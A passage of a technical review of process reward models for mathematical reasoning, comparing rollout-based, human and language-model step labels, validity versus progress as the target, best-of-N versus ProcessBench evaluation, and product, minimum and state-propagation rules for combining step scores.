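| Hard mathematics questions, selected | GPT-5 | 4 of 29 (14%) |
| Hard mathematics questions, selected | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| Hard mathematics questions, selected | Claude 4 Sonnet | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| Hard mathematics questions, selected | o4-mini | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| Choosing the better of two responses | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% |
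| Choosing the better of two responses | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% |
| Choosing the better of two responses | RM-R1, 7B | 44% |
| AIME problems that some of the models never solved | four small models | 231 of 239 (97%) |

The first four rows come from *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025). It used 32 questions that a baseline model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Lucky answers are more likely on such questions, so the rates are probably well above those on ordinary problems. The samples are also small, but the results show that strong models from 2025 still reached correct answers through unsound reasoning.

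The AIME row uses an even more selective sample. Deng collected right answers to problems that at least one of four compared models had never answered correctly in 4,096 attempts. Two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, graded the reasoning and agreed on 228 of the 239 solutions, but nearly every verdict was "wrong", so they would have agreed on most solutions by chance. Humans checked only a few solutions. Gemini judged five of the 74 right answers to the divisor problem to be rigorous.

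The middle rows come from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that write a critique of two responses and then say which is better. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each critique with a human critique of the same responses, and counted it as flawed if the two differed too much. Versions of this method were right on 80% to 94% of 49 hand-labelled critiques. Some of the critiques counted as flawed may therefore have been sound but raised a different point. On MATH, they found that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model, and they attribute the difference to the number of possible answers.

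Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions to MATH, AIME and Omni-MATH problems. Every Llama and Qwen model they tested produced some correct answers with flawed reasoning, and sampling more solutions did not significantly reduce these false positives. They counted skipped steps as flaws, along with logical, conceptual and calculation errors, but annotators could ignore minor slips. GPT-4o and other models were poor at detecting such solutions. The low rate in the MATH result was measured by a language model, so it may be partly due to flaws the model missed.

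In *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), human graders judged only 3.8% of a DeepSeek model's solutions to Olympiad problems to be fully correct. Two fallacies were more common in solutions that included a final answer: proving a general claim from a few examples, and finding the answer by trial and error. Both can easily give the right number without a valid argument.

### Two ways to clean the labels

Xie and colleagues' filter targets errors that the solver repairs. For each rollout that reaches the right answer, a second language model reads the problem, the earlier steps, the step in question and the rollout. It decides whether the step was correct or whether the rollout had to fix a flaw in it. In the second case the rollout counts as a failure for that step, even though its answer is right. The hard label is then 1 if any success remains. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the results were:

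| Solver | Accuracy, before and after | F1, before and after | Wrong steps labelled wrong, per 100 steps | Correct steps labelled correct, per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1.5B, base | 65.5% → 66.9% | 0.698 → 0.731 | 40 → 45 | 26 → 22 |
| Maths 7B, instruct | 66.5% → 69.3% | 0.671 → 0.729 | 34 → 41 | 32 → 28 |
| General 7B, instruct | 61.0% → 68.2% | 0.521 → 0.685 | 21 → 35 | 40 → 34 |
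| General 32B, instruct | 63.1% → 66.7% | 0.549 → 0.680 | 22 → 35 | 41 → 31 |

The filter can change a label from 1 to 0 but never from 0 to 1, so it can't increase the number of correct steps labelled correct. If F1 measured how well the labels find correct steps, the same calculation would show that number rising in every row, so F1 must refer to wrong steps. Xie and colleagues describe the gain as better precision with similar recall, which sounds like a measure of correct steps, but that reading fits the arithmetic only if they drew new rollouts for the second measurement.

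On this reading, the filter found many more wrong steps but also rejected some correct ones. For the general 32B solver, it correctly labeled 13 more wrong steps per 100 but mislabeled about 9 more correct ones. The net gain is much smaller than the rise in F1 from 0.549 to 0.680 suggests.

The loss of correct steps is a little surprising, because the judge has to reject every successful rollout before the hard label changes. If four of eight rollouts from a flawed step succeed and the judge independently recognises each repair 80% of the time, it rejects all four only 41% of the time. The same rule should protect sound steps even more. Correct steps are probably lost because the judge's mistakes aren't independent. It judges the same step each time and may reject it for the same bad reason. Its prompt also counts a "misleading direction" as a flaw, while PRM800K's annotators could mark a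 poor but technically valid suggestion as neutral.

With the filter, the labels also no longer depend only on final answers. The prompt asks whether the step "is actually correct", so the judge itself assesses validity, with the rollout as extra evidence. A 14-billion-parameter judge gave broadly similar results.

The filter can't help with valid steps from which the solver fails to reach the correct answer, because a failed rollout doesn't show whether the step was wrong. To correct labels on such steps, Xie and colleagues replace a label with the PRM's own score when the two differ by more than a set amount, then train again. This works only if the label is usually wrong when the two differ that much, and they don't report how accurate the revised labels are.

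SCAN, a method from Ding and colleagues that uses no second judge, first estimates V(0), the solver's success rate given only the problem, which they call self-confidence. It drops problems where this rate is low. For the rest, it treats every step of a solution with the right answer as correct and runs rollouts only on solutions with the wrong answer.

SCAN then softens the labels of the two steps before the predicted error. Each gets its success rate divided by V(0), capped at 1, and earlier steps get 1. In the example with 7, 7, 3, 1 and 0 successes, if V(0) is 0.75, the labels are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.17 and 0, instead of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The flawed third step gets 0.5 rather than 0, but the PRM no longer learns that it is certainly correct. Sun and colleagues also divide by V(0) to adjust for difficulty.

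To measure the noise, Ding and colleagues again used ProcessBench as a stand-in for their training data, which has no human labels. SCAN reduced the share of noisy samples from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama-3.1-8B as the labeller, and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They call a sample clean when the predicted position of the first error matches the human one, so a prediction that is one step late makes the whole solution noisy. This measure is stricter than step accuracy. If each of seven step labels were independently right 90% of the time, all seven would be right only 48% of the time.

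Much of the reduction probably comes from selection. SCAN keeps the problems on which rollouts work well, and leaving out hard problems doesn't make their labels more accurate. Selection also explains why the Qwen model improved less. Its late predictions were mostly on problems it is good at, which SCAN keeps.

Neither method removes flawed solutions that happen to reach the right answer. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that rollouts can label such a solution as entirely correct, and SCAN's shortcut for right answers relies on these solutions being rare. When they checked 20 errors of each type, a PRM trained with SCAN handled 15 calculation errors correctly, but only 9 logical and 10 conceptual ones.

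### Should a step score measure validity or progress?

Xie and colleagues call correctness "an intrinsic property of the reasoning trajectory" and conclude that it shouldn't depend on the solver. If one solver's rollouts label 481 as an acceptable prime and another's don't, at least one label is mathematically wrong. On this view, all the disagreements above are noise in the rollout labels.

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues judge a step reward by how well it helps search and training find solutions with the right final answer. They argue that a solver may need to write simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to the answer, so rewarding only valid steps could discourage useful exploration.

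Setlur and colleagues also argue against using the success probability alone. Suppose a search keeps two partial solutions at a time. One has a success probability of 0.60, and its possible next steps lead to 0.58 and 0.55. The other has 0.30, and its best next step leads to 0.50. Keeping the two highest values retains both continuations of the first solution, although both steps lowered the success probability, and drops the step that raised it by 0.20. (These values are invented, but the paper's example has the same structure.) Setlur and colleagues therefore add a multiple of the step's advantage to its success probability. The added term matters most when the search can keep only a few candidates.

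The choice of solver also matters for reinforcement learning. Adding the advantage of the solver being trained to the outcome reward gives the same update as the outcome reward alone, because standard training methods already estimate that advantage. The advantage is therefore measured with a separate solver, the prover. A very weak prover fails from almost any point in a solution and a very strong one succeeds from almost any point, so both give nearly every step an advantage of about zero.

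One way to build a stronger prover is to sample K solutions and pick the best. With a perfect verifier, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the original solver's chance of success. This probability is also the expected hard label from K rollouts. If a step raises p from 0.1 to 0.3, its advantage is 0.20 for K = 1, 0.42 for K = 4 and only 0.03 for K = 32. Setlur and colleagues also found that K should be above 1 but not too large. Similarly, Ding and colleagues found that labels are most valid when the solver's ability matches the difficulty of the problem.

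Setlur and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Search guided by their advantage-based verifiers was over 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among finished solutions with the same amount of computation. Reinforcement learning with the verifiers needed about a fifth to a sixth as many samples and raised accuracy by over 6%. These are strong results for advantage as a guide to right answers, but the experiments weren't designed to measure whether the rewarded steps were valid.

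The two sides mostly want the scores for different purposes. A search program has to decide which steps to sample from next. It gains little by sampling from a valid step that the solver can't finish from, and a flawed step does little harm if the solver reliably repairs it. For search, the relevant score is the probability of success under the solver that will continue from the step, and it is an advantage that this probability changes with the solver.

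Someone who checks a proof, teaches from a worked solution or audits an AI system's reasoning needs to know whether each step is valid. The false claim that 481 is prime can mislead a student even if a stronger model could have recovered from it. Using a better solver for the rollouts wouldn't make the scores measure validity, because a better solver would recover from more of the mistakes.

Choosing what to reward in training is harder. Progress is a sensible target if correct final answers are hard to reach by bad reasoning, as they seem to be on easier mathematics problems. But when a model picks the better of two responses, a poor argument reaches the right verdict about half the time, and a step that makes that verdict more likely earns credit however bad the argument is. Advantage can be no more reliable than the check on the final answer. In such tasks there is a stronger case for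 rewarding validity and for having people judge some of the reasoning.

Human annotators also disagree with one another, but this can't explain most of the gap that Xie and colleagues measured. Uesato and colleagues' annotators disagreed on the first error about 8% of the time. Even if 8% of the PRM800K labels were wrong and the rollout labels were right in every one of those cases, the best solver's accuracy would be no higher than about 75%.

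## Does picking better solutions show that the step scores are right?

Much of the evidence for step scores learned from final answers, including the log-ratio verifier's gains on MATH, comes from best-of-N selection, but this test measures only whether the chosen solution's final answer is correct.

### Passing the test without locating errors

A hypothetical scorer could give 0.9 to every step except the last, which gets 0.9 if the final answer is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. If each solution's score is its lowest step score, this scorer would pick a right answer whenever the candidates include one, which is the best possible result in best-of-N. On ProcessBench it would pass every sound solution, but it would locate an error only when the first mistake is in the last step. If that is true of 5% of the flawed solutions, its F1 would be 2 × 5 × 100 / 105 = 9.5.

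A perfect judge of steps can do worse than an outcome-trained verifier in best-of-N selection. Suppose two of eight candidate solutions reach the right answer, both through flawed reasoning, and the other six reach wrong answers. All eight contain flawed reasoning, so the validity of the steps gives no reason to prefer the two with the right answer, and a random choice from the eight would succeed a quarter of the time.

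Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested an example of the first kind of scorer in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They compared a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model with a PRM of the same size. Choosing among eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter solver, the outcome model averaged 68.9% over seven benchmarks, the PRM 69.3% and majority voting 66.2%. To get step scores from the outcome model, they gave it each prefix as if it were a complete solution. Its F1 on ProcessBench was 38.9, compared with 78.3 for the PRM.

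They also collected the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a flawed step, all of which best-of-N counts as successes, and measured how often each scorer located the error. On average across the subsets, a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels located it in 3.8% of solutions, and one trained on PRM800K's human labels in 38.2%. These averages weight the seven GSM8K solutions as heavily as the 259 from Omni-MATH. Pooling all 521 solutions gives about 3.6% and 33%.

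A good best-of-N result is therefore evidence only that the scorer, with a particular rule for combining step scores, is good at ranking a particular solver's finished solutions by whether their final answers are correct.

Zhang and colleagues argue that developing PRMs with best-of-N in mind has made them behave like outcome models. In four of the released PRMs they examined, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, much more often than in their own PRMs. But a scorer that estimated V perfectly would produce the same pattern, since V ends at 0 in every solution with a wrong answer. So would a scorer of prefix soundness, which can fall during a solution but never recover. The pattern shows that the scores are not independent judgments of single steps, but it doesn't show that best-of-N caused this. The rollout labels used to train some of these models could explain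 it on their own.

### The rule that combines the step scores

If a scorer estimated V exactly, the lowest score, the product and the last score would all separate right answers from wrong ones, because only a wrong solution ends at 0. Real estimates are less exact, and then the choice of rule can change the winner. In this invented example, the scorer rates two solutions to the same problem:

| Solution | Step scores | Lowest | Product | Mean | Last |
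|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right answer | 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.065 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| B, wrong answer | 0.60, 0.70, 0.50, 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.074 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

Solution B wins under the lowest score and the product, while solution A wins under the last score and, barely, the mean. A loses under the first two rules because the problem still looked hard after its opening steps, which is weak evidence about how the solution ended. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue against multiplying rollout-based scores because each score already includes the risk of later mistakes, so the product counts the same risk several times. In their tests, the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollout labels, while the product or the lowest score worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a language model. But choosing solutions by the last score alone ignores the intermediate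 scores.

Solution length also affects which solution is picked. If every step scores 0.6, the product is 0.078 for five steps and 0.006 for ten, so the shorter solution ranks much higher. At 0.98 per step, the products are closer, at 0.90 and 0.82. Summing positive scores instead favours longer solutions.

Two papers ran best-of-8 with the same solver and several of the same scorers, but Zhang and colleagues ranked solutions by the product of their step scores, while Ding and colleagues used the lowest step score. The averages below are recalculated over the four benchmarks that both papers used. EurusPRM is a pair of openly released log-ratio verifiers.

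| Scorer | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting (no scorer) | 69.0 | 68.7 |
| EurusPRM, stage 1 | 65.8 | 68.3 |
| EurusPRM, stage 2 | 66.1 | 69.2 |
| PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels | 68.2 | 68.3 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.9 | 69.3 |

The stage 2 log-ratio verifier is three points worse than majority voting in one column and half a point better in the other. Each paper sampled its own solutions, but the results for majority voting and the other PRMs differ by less than half a point between the papers, so sampling probably isn't the main cause of the gap. A likely explanation is that the log-ratio scores of sound steps were not close to 1, which would make their product depend heavily on solution length. On ProcessBench, the same model passed only 18% of the sound solutions to Olympiad-level problems from OlympiadBench.

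### Both tests on one 4-billion-parameter model

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest comparison of these methods so far in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. They trained each verifier on about 197,000 solutions, starting from the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The log-ratio verifier and AutoPSV used only outcome labels, while SCAN used Ding and colleagues' softened rollout labels. For best-of-8, a 7-billion-parameter solver generated the candidates, and each method kept its usual combining rule.

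| Verifier | F1, GSM8K | F1, MATH | F1, OlympiadBench | F1, Omni-MATH | ProcessBench average | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | – | – | – | – | – | 67.8 |
| Log-ratio | 56.8 | 44.8 | 30.3 | 34.0 | 41.5 | 68.8 |
| AutoPSV | 63.6 | 48.4 | 34.3 | 34.8 | 45.3 | 67.4 |
| SCAN | 81.3 | 68.7 | 52.0 | 45.0 | 61.7 | 69.2 |

The log-ratio verifier and SCAN differ by 0.4 points on best-of-8 and by 20.2 points on ProcessBench. The log-ratio verifier beat SCAN on two of the five best-of-8 benchmarks. AutoPSV located errors better than the log-ratio verifier but chose worse solutions, scoring slightly below majority voting.

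The best-of-8 scale leaves little room for scorers to differ. At least one of the eight candidates was right on 78.1% of problems, so a perfect scorer could gain only 10.3 points over majority voting. SCAN gained 1.4 points and the log-ratio verifier gained 1.0. The reasoning verifier that the same paper introduces did better than all of them on both tests.

Training on more solutions improved the outcome-trained verifiers. When trained on only 3,200 solutions, the log-ratio verifier scored 26.7 on ProcessBench and AutoPSV scored 28.6. Fan and colleagues conclude that earlier outcome-supervised methods don't give reliable step labels, and they suggest that the scores lack an explicit analysis of the steps. The low F1 scores support that conclusion, but the comparison with SCAN can't test their suggestion, because SCAN doesn't analyse the steps in words either.

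ProcessBench also supports conclusions only about finding first errors in solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models. A low F1 is evidence against using the scores to find mistakes, but the scores could still be good estimates of V for some solver, as the tan 100° problem showed. F1 also depends on how the scores are converted into yes-or-no verdicts. Zheng and colleagues, for example, chose the threshold for two of the PRMs they tested by maximising F1 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. Log-ratio scores have no natural threshold.

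Different thresholds or ways of computing the scores could explain why published figures for EurusPRM differ. Zhang and colleagues gave its two versions 31.2 and 31.3, while Fan and colleagues gave them 34.5 and 46.6. The 15-point difference for the second version is three-quarters as large as the gap between the log-ratio verifier and SCAN.

Two other papers also give 31.2 and 31.3, but these are probably copies, not new measurements. Zheng and colleagues report that another PRM, from the company Skywork, passed 69.2% of the sound MATH solutions, which fits the printed F1 of 53.6. The other three papers give the same F1 but a pass rate of 62.2%, which doesn't fit it.

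### Rollout-trained models and two repairs

SCAN's score of 61.7 is unusually high for a model trained on rollout labels. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the released PRM from *Math-Shepherd* scored 31.5, and two others that roughly follow its method scored 28.4 and 26.6. A PRM trained on PRM800K scored 56.5.

The two lowest-scoring models did especially badly on the hard problems in OlympiadBench, where they located 8.2% and 10.1% of the errors and passed only 43% and 51% of the sound solutions. The flawed solutions there average 8.9 steps, so marking a random step in each would locate at least 11% of the errors. The models left some flawed solutions unmarked, so they may have done better than chance when they did mark a step. But they wrongly rejected about half of the sound solutions, as one would expect if their scores track a solver's chance of success, which is low on hard problems.

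*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* reports gains on both tests from two repairs to rollout labels. A PRM trained on raw hard labels had an average F1 score of 30.4 on ProcessBench. Filtering out rollouts that corrected the step raised this to 44.3, and replacing labels that strongly conflicted with the PRM's predictions raised it to 57.4. These F1 scores don't quite match the accuracies printed beside them. Recalculating them from the accuracies gives 31.1, 47.0 and 57.7, so the order and rough size of the gains hold.

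The second repair was meant mainly to rescue sound steps that the solver couldn't finish from. It works, but on hard problems it mostly improves error detection. On OlympiadBench, the share of errors that the PRM located rose from 22.5% to 35.8%, while the share of sound solutions it passed hardly moved (61.2% before, 60.5% after). Only on Omni-MATH did it pass noticeably more sound solutions, 61.9% instead of 55.7%.

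The best-of-8 results, averaged over four benchmarks, depend strongly on the solver. "Greedy" means the single answer the solver produces by always choosing the most likely next token.

| Solver (Qwen2.5) | Greedy | Majority voting | Raw labels | First repair | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 59.8 | 66.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 65.4 |
| 7B | 68.8 | 72.1 | 70.1 | 71.2 | 73.0 |
| 14B | 72.7 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 75.9 |
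| 32B | 77.9 | 75.1 | 69.7 | 75.1 | 76.5 |

Xie and colleagues take the joint improvement as evidence that more faithful step scores directly improve the ranking of solutions. Their design supports this fairly well, since the three PRMs have the same size, training solutions and combining rule (the mean), and each repair helped with every solver. But a 27-point gain on ProcessBench came with a gain of only 2.9 to 6.8 points on best-of-8. Against majority voting, the fully repaired PRM ranges from 0.9 points worse to 1.4 points better. With the 32B solver, the greedy answer beat every scorer they tested. Whether the same PRM looks useful therefore depends on the solver and the baseline.

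PRMs trained in different ways can be equally good at picking solutions even when their ProcessBench scores differ widely. In the best-of-8 tests by Zhang and colleagues, the rollout-trained model that scores 26.6 on ProcessBench and the PRM800K model that scores 56.5 both averaged 64.9%.

### Rollouts or a language model as the labeller?

Zhang and colleagues compared sources of labels by labelling 860,000 solutions twice, once with eight rollouts per step and once by asking a 72-billion-parameter language model whether each step was correct. They trained a PRM on each set of labels and added two PRMs trained on existing data to the comparison.

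| Source of labels | Training samples | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | ProcessBench average | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model, same new data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ. The PRM trained on rollout labels did better on GSM8K, while the one trained on the language model's labels did better on harder problems. On OlympiadBench, the rollout-trained PRM passed 41.3% of the sound solutions, and the other PRM passed 97.1%. Both results are what one would expect if rollout labels follow V.

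The two tests rank the last three rows in opposite orders, which Zhang and colleagues treat as an important finding. I would read less into it. The best-of-8 averages differ by at most one point, all are below majority voting's 66.2, and the comparison uses the product rule, which works poorly for rollout-trained PRMs. About two-thirds of the rollout PRM's lead over the human-label PRM also comes from one of the seven benchmarks, Minerva Math (41.9% against 37.1%). Best-of-8 hardly distinguishes these PRMs, and the results don't show that better error detection makes selection worse.

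Zhang and colleagues combined the two labellers by keeping only the solutions for which the rollouts and the language model located the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the language model's labels. A larger version of this method produced their released PRMs, which score 73.5 (7B) and 78.3 (72B). As with Xie and colleagues' filter, the labels no longer depend only on final answers.

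They also varied the number of successful rollouts needed to call a step correct, and results on both tests got worse as the requirement rose above one. Sun and colleagues found that almost any cut-off on their ratio beat the one-success rule, but their ratio adjusts for the problem's difficulty. A fixed cut-off of, say, four successes out of eight doesn't, so it rejects most sound steps on any problem that the solver usually fails.

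## Can step scores be learned by combining them into a predicted outcome?

Rollout labels give a PRM a target for every step before training starts, and those targets depend on what the solver can repair or finish. Another approach treats the quality of each step as unobserved and sets no targets for individual steps. The model scores every step, and a fixed formula combines the scores into a prediction of whether the final answer is right. Training compares this prediction with the outcome label and passes the error back through the formula to the step scores. The log-ratio verifier also splits one outcome among the steps, but it needs two language models to score a solution instead of one.

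### How the product rule divides the blame

Let h(t) be the verifier's estimate of the chance that step t goes wrong, given that all earlier steps are sound. The chance that the first t steps are all sound is then

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

The product rule is the chain rule of probability, so it doesn't assume that errors in different steps are independent. For a solution with T steps, it uses S(T) as the predicted probability of a right answer. The loss is −ln S(T) if the answer is right and −ln(1 − S(T)) if it is wrong.

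Suppose a verifier gives the steps of a three-step solution error chances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. The predicted chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405. If the answer is wrong, the rule implies that at least one step failed. The first error is at step 1 with probability 0.1, at step 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and at step 3 with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. These add up to 0.595, the predicted chance of failure. Dividing each by 0.595 gives the probability that the first error was at that step, given that the answer is wrong, which is 17% for step 1, 76% for step 2 and 8% for step 3 (rounded).

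The outcome label showed only that something went wrong, and the verifier's existing scores entirely determined how the blame was divided. If the error chances were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the predicted chance of success would still be 0.405, but the blame would be split 17%, 15% and 68%.

Training can therefore reinforce a wrong guess about which step contains the error. After a wrong answer, gradient descent raises the log-odds of an error at step t in proportion to h(t) × S(T) / (1 − S(T)). In the example, this is 0.34 for step 2 and 0.068 for each of the others, so the log-odds for step 2 rise five times as fast even if the real mistake is in step 3. If training continued on this solution alone, and each score could move separately, the error chance of step 2 would reach 0.9 by the time the other two had risen to 0.14. Step 2 would then get 84% of the blame and step 3 only 1%.

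Training on other solutions can correct this mistake. Each solution with a right answer lowers the log-odds of an error at each of its steps, in proportion to h(t). If steps like step 2 also appear in many such solutions, their predicted error chances fall, and the blame for failures shifts to other steps. This works only if the network gives similar steps similar scores and those steps appear alongside a variety of other steps.

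### Errors that always occur together

Suppose a solver sometimes misremembers a formula in step 2 and then always puts numbers into it in step 3, so that either both steps are wrong or neither is. Suppose also that 10% of the solutions with this pair of errors reach the right answer anyway. Let u and v be the chances of being sound that a verifier gives to the flawed step 2 and the flawed step 3. If all the other steps are sound, the loss depends only on the product uv and is lowest when uv = 0.1. Three verifiers that fit equally well are:

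| Verifier | Score of the wrong formula (u) | Score of the substitution (v) | Predicted success | First step below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | step 2 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | step 3 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.10 | step 2 |

A human annotator would mark step 2, so A and C would be right on ProcessBench and B would be wrong. Final answers don't distinguish them, however many solutions of the same kind we add. Distinguishing them would take a solution with only one of the two errors, or a human label on one of the steps.

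The problem goes beyond pairs of errors. The verifier reads the whole prefix when it scores a step, so it could give every step before the last an error chance of 0 and put its whole prediction into the last step. It would then be an ordinary outcome reward model in the form of a PRM, with exactly the same loss. Under the product rule, step scores can locate errors but don't have to. The network and its earlier training determine which of these equally good solutions it reaches.

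### Product, minimum and geometric mean

Two alternatives to the product are the lowest step score and the geometric mean, which is the product raised to the power 1/T. The table shows the result of each rule for the worked example and two invented 20-step solutions. The shares show how the correction to the log-odds after a wrong answer is divided among the steps.

| Rule | Predicted success, worked example | Share of the correction for steps 1, 2, 3 | 20 steps, all scored 0.97 | 19 steps scored 0.99, one scored 0.01 |
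|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.405 | 14%, 71%, 14% | 0.54 | 0.008 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Geometric mean | 0.74 | 14%, 71%, 14% | 0.97 | 0.79 |

Multiplying step scores tends to give long solutions a low predicted chance of success. To predict a 90% chance of success for a 20-step solution, the verifier has to score each step at about 0.995.

Taking the minimum of the step scores avoids this problem with length, but it corrects only one step at a time. After a wrong answer, the lowest score falls further and the others don't change. A wrong guess about which step is mistaken therefore persists even more than it does under the product. If the real mistake is in a step that scores slightly higher, the verifier never learns about it from this solution.

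The geometric mean also removes the effect of length, but it dilutes a single error. A 20-step solution with one almost certainly wrong step still gets a predicted success of 0.79. To bring that down to 0.1 while the other steps stay at 0.99, the bad step would have to score about 10⁻²⁰. Training can more easily lower the scores of sound steps as well, which makes the error harder to locate.

*Learning Discriminative Process Reward Models without Step Labels*, presented in 2026, uses this approach with outcome labels only. It treats step quality as a latent variable and passes the outcome loss back through a combining function that emphasises low-scoring steps, such as the geometric mean. The geometric mean gives low scores more weight than an ordinary average does, but much less than the product does. The resulting classifier scores steps directly, which the abstract contrasts with implicit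 reward models that need more compute to run and are easier to exploit. The abstract calls its performance competitive in search and on PRM benchmarks but gives no figures, so it doesn't show how much the dilution matters in practice.

The rule for combining step scores in training can differ from the rule used to rank finished solutions. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares four ways of ranking solutions and finds that the maximum step score does poorly, while the mean does slightly better than the minimum. It still adopts the minimum, arguing that one error invalidates a proof. That argument better supports using the minimum to judge whether a solution is valid than to choose the best of N solutions.

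### Conditional reward modelling with answers only

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) builds on the product rule in a method called conditional reward modelling (CRM). It defines a wrong state as one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer, so a solution with a right answer has never been in a wrong state. A mistake that the solver repairs therefore counts as sound, and so does flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In the pen problem, the loss would raise the score of the step 4 × 3 = 14.

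They also describe ln S(t) as the log-likelihood of eventually reaching the right answer from the current step, which would make S(t) the success probability V(t). The two can't be equal in general, because S starts at 1 for every problem and can only fall, while V starts at the solver's success rate and can rise or fall. After the valid opening steps of the tan 100° problem, S should still be close to 1 and V close to 0. S(t) is therefore more like the human judgment that a prefix is sound, which is a good reason to try the method.

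CRM as published uses three losses. Two use only outcome labels, raising S(T) for right answers and lowering it for wrong ones. The third uses the position of the first error in each wrong solution and raises the predicted probability that the first error occurs at that step. These positions are rollout labels from the *Math-Shepherd* dataset, so the published method does train on step labels, though no person judged the steps.

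Zhang, Shan and colleagues varied the share of the data used for the third loss to test how much it matters. At 0%, CRM learns from outcome labels alone. The table gives best-of-N accuracy on 500 MATH problems. All the verifiers start from the same 3-billion-parameter model and train on the same data.

| Verifier | N = 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 46.2 | 46.0 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 44.8 |
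| Outcome reward model | 51.6 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 49.0 | 49.2 |
| Log-ratio verifier | 52.4 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.2 | 53.0 |
| CRM, outcome labels only | 47.0 | 44.2 | 41.6 | 39.2 | 38.2 |
| CRM, 10% of first-error positions | 52.4 | 51.2 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 47.6 |
| CRM, all first-error positions | 53.0 | 56.4 | 56.6 | 55.8 | 56.6 |

The outcome-only form did worse than an ordinary outcome reward model at every number of candidates N, and worse than majority voting from N = 16 upward. Its accuracy fell as N grew, as Cobbe and colleagues also saw beyond 400 candidates. Adding first-error positions for a tenth of the applicable data raised accuracy at N = 128 by more than nine points.

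Poor generalization is a more likely explanation for this failure than the inability to separate steps. Training may have divided blame among steps in a way that fit the training solutions but carried over badly to new ones, where the same kinds of steps occur in different combinations. The inability to separate steps doesn't directly explain the failure, because best-of-N ranks solutions by S(T), which is exactly what the outcome labels train. A product-rule verifier can also imitate an outcome reward model perfectly, so it should be able to do as well as one. The experiment doesn't test the generalization explanation, and the length effect of the product could also contribute.

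These results all concern choosing among solutions. The closest thing to a ProcessBench figure for CRM comes from later work that retrained it with added human step labels.

### Letting a solution recover from an error

Under the product rule, a prefix score can fall but never rise. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* treats repaired errors as label noise, but modern solvers often fix their own mistakes. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that combining step scores often fails to reward long solutions that recover this way, because verification stops at the first mistake.

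In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, published in September 2026, Gan, Zhou and colleagues give each prefix one of two states. It is valid if it has no unresolved error and invalid otherwise. For each step, the model predicts a break probability a(t), the chance that the step makes a valid prefix invalid, and a repair probability b(t), the chance that it makes an invalid prefix valid again. If G(t) is the probability that the prefix is valid after step t, then

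G(t) = G(t−1) × (1 − a(t)) + (1 − G(t−1)) × b(t),

with G(0) = 1. The outcome label trains G at the last step. Setting every b(t) to 0 gives the product rule.

One example simplifies 7/√75. Before the fourth step, the prefix scores 0.987. The fourth step is supposed to cancel a common factor of 7, but 75 isn't divisible by 7, and the step leaves the expression unchanged. The model gives it a break probability of 0.600 and a repair probability of 0.358, so the score falls to 0.987 × 0.400 + 0.013 × 0.358 = 0.399. The next step correctly rewrites √75 as 5√3, with a break probability of 0.018 and a repair probability of 0.682, and the score rises to 0.399 × 0.982 + 0.601 × 0.682 = 0.802. Under the product rule, the score would have dropped slightly, to 0.392.

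A right answer also doesn't show whether every step was valid or a later step repaired an error. If the model already judges an early prefix invalid, a right answer implies only that one or more of the remaining steps repaired it. Gan and colleagues state that the outcome constrains the combined effect of those steps, and that the model has to learn from context where the repair happened. A model trained only on outcome labels could even mark every unfinished prefix invalid and treat the last step as the repair in solutions that turn out right.

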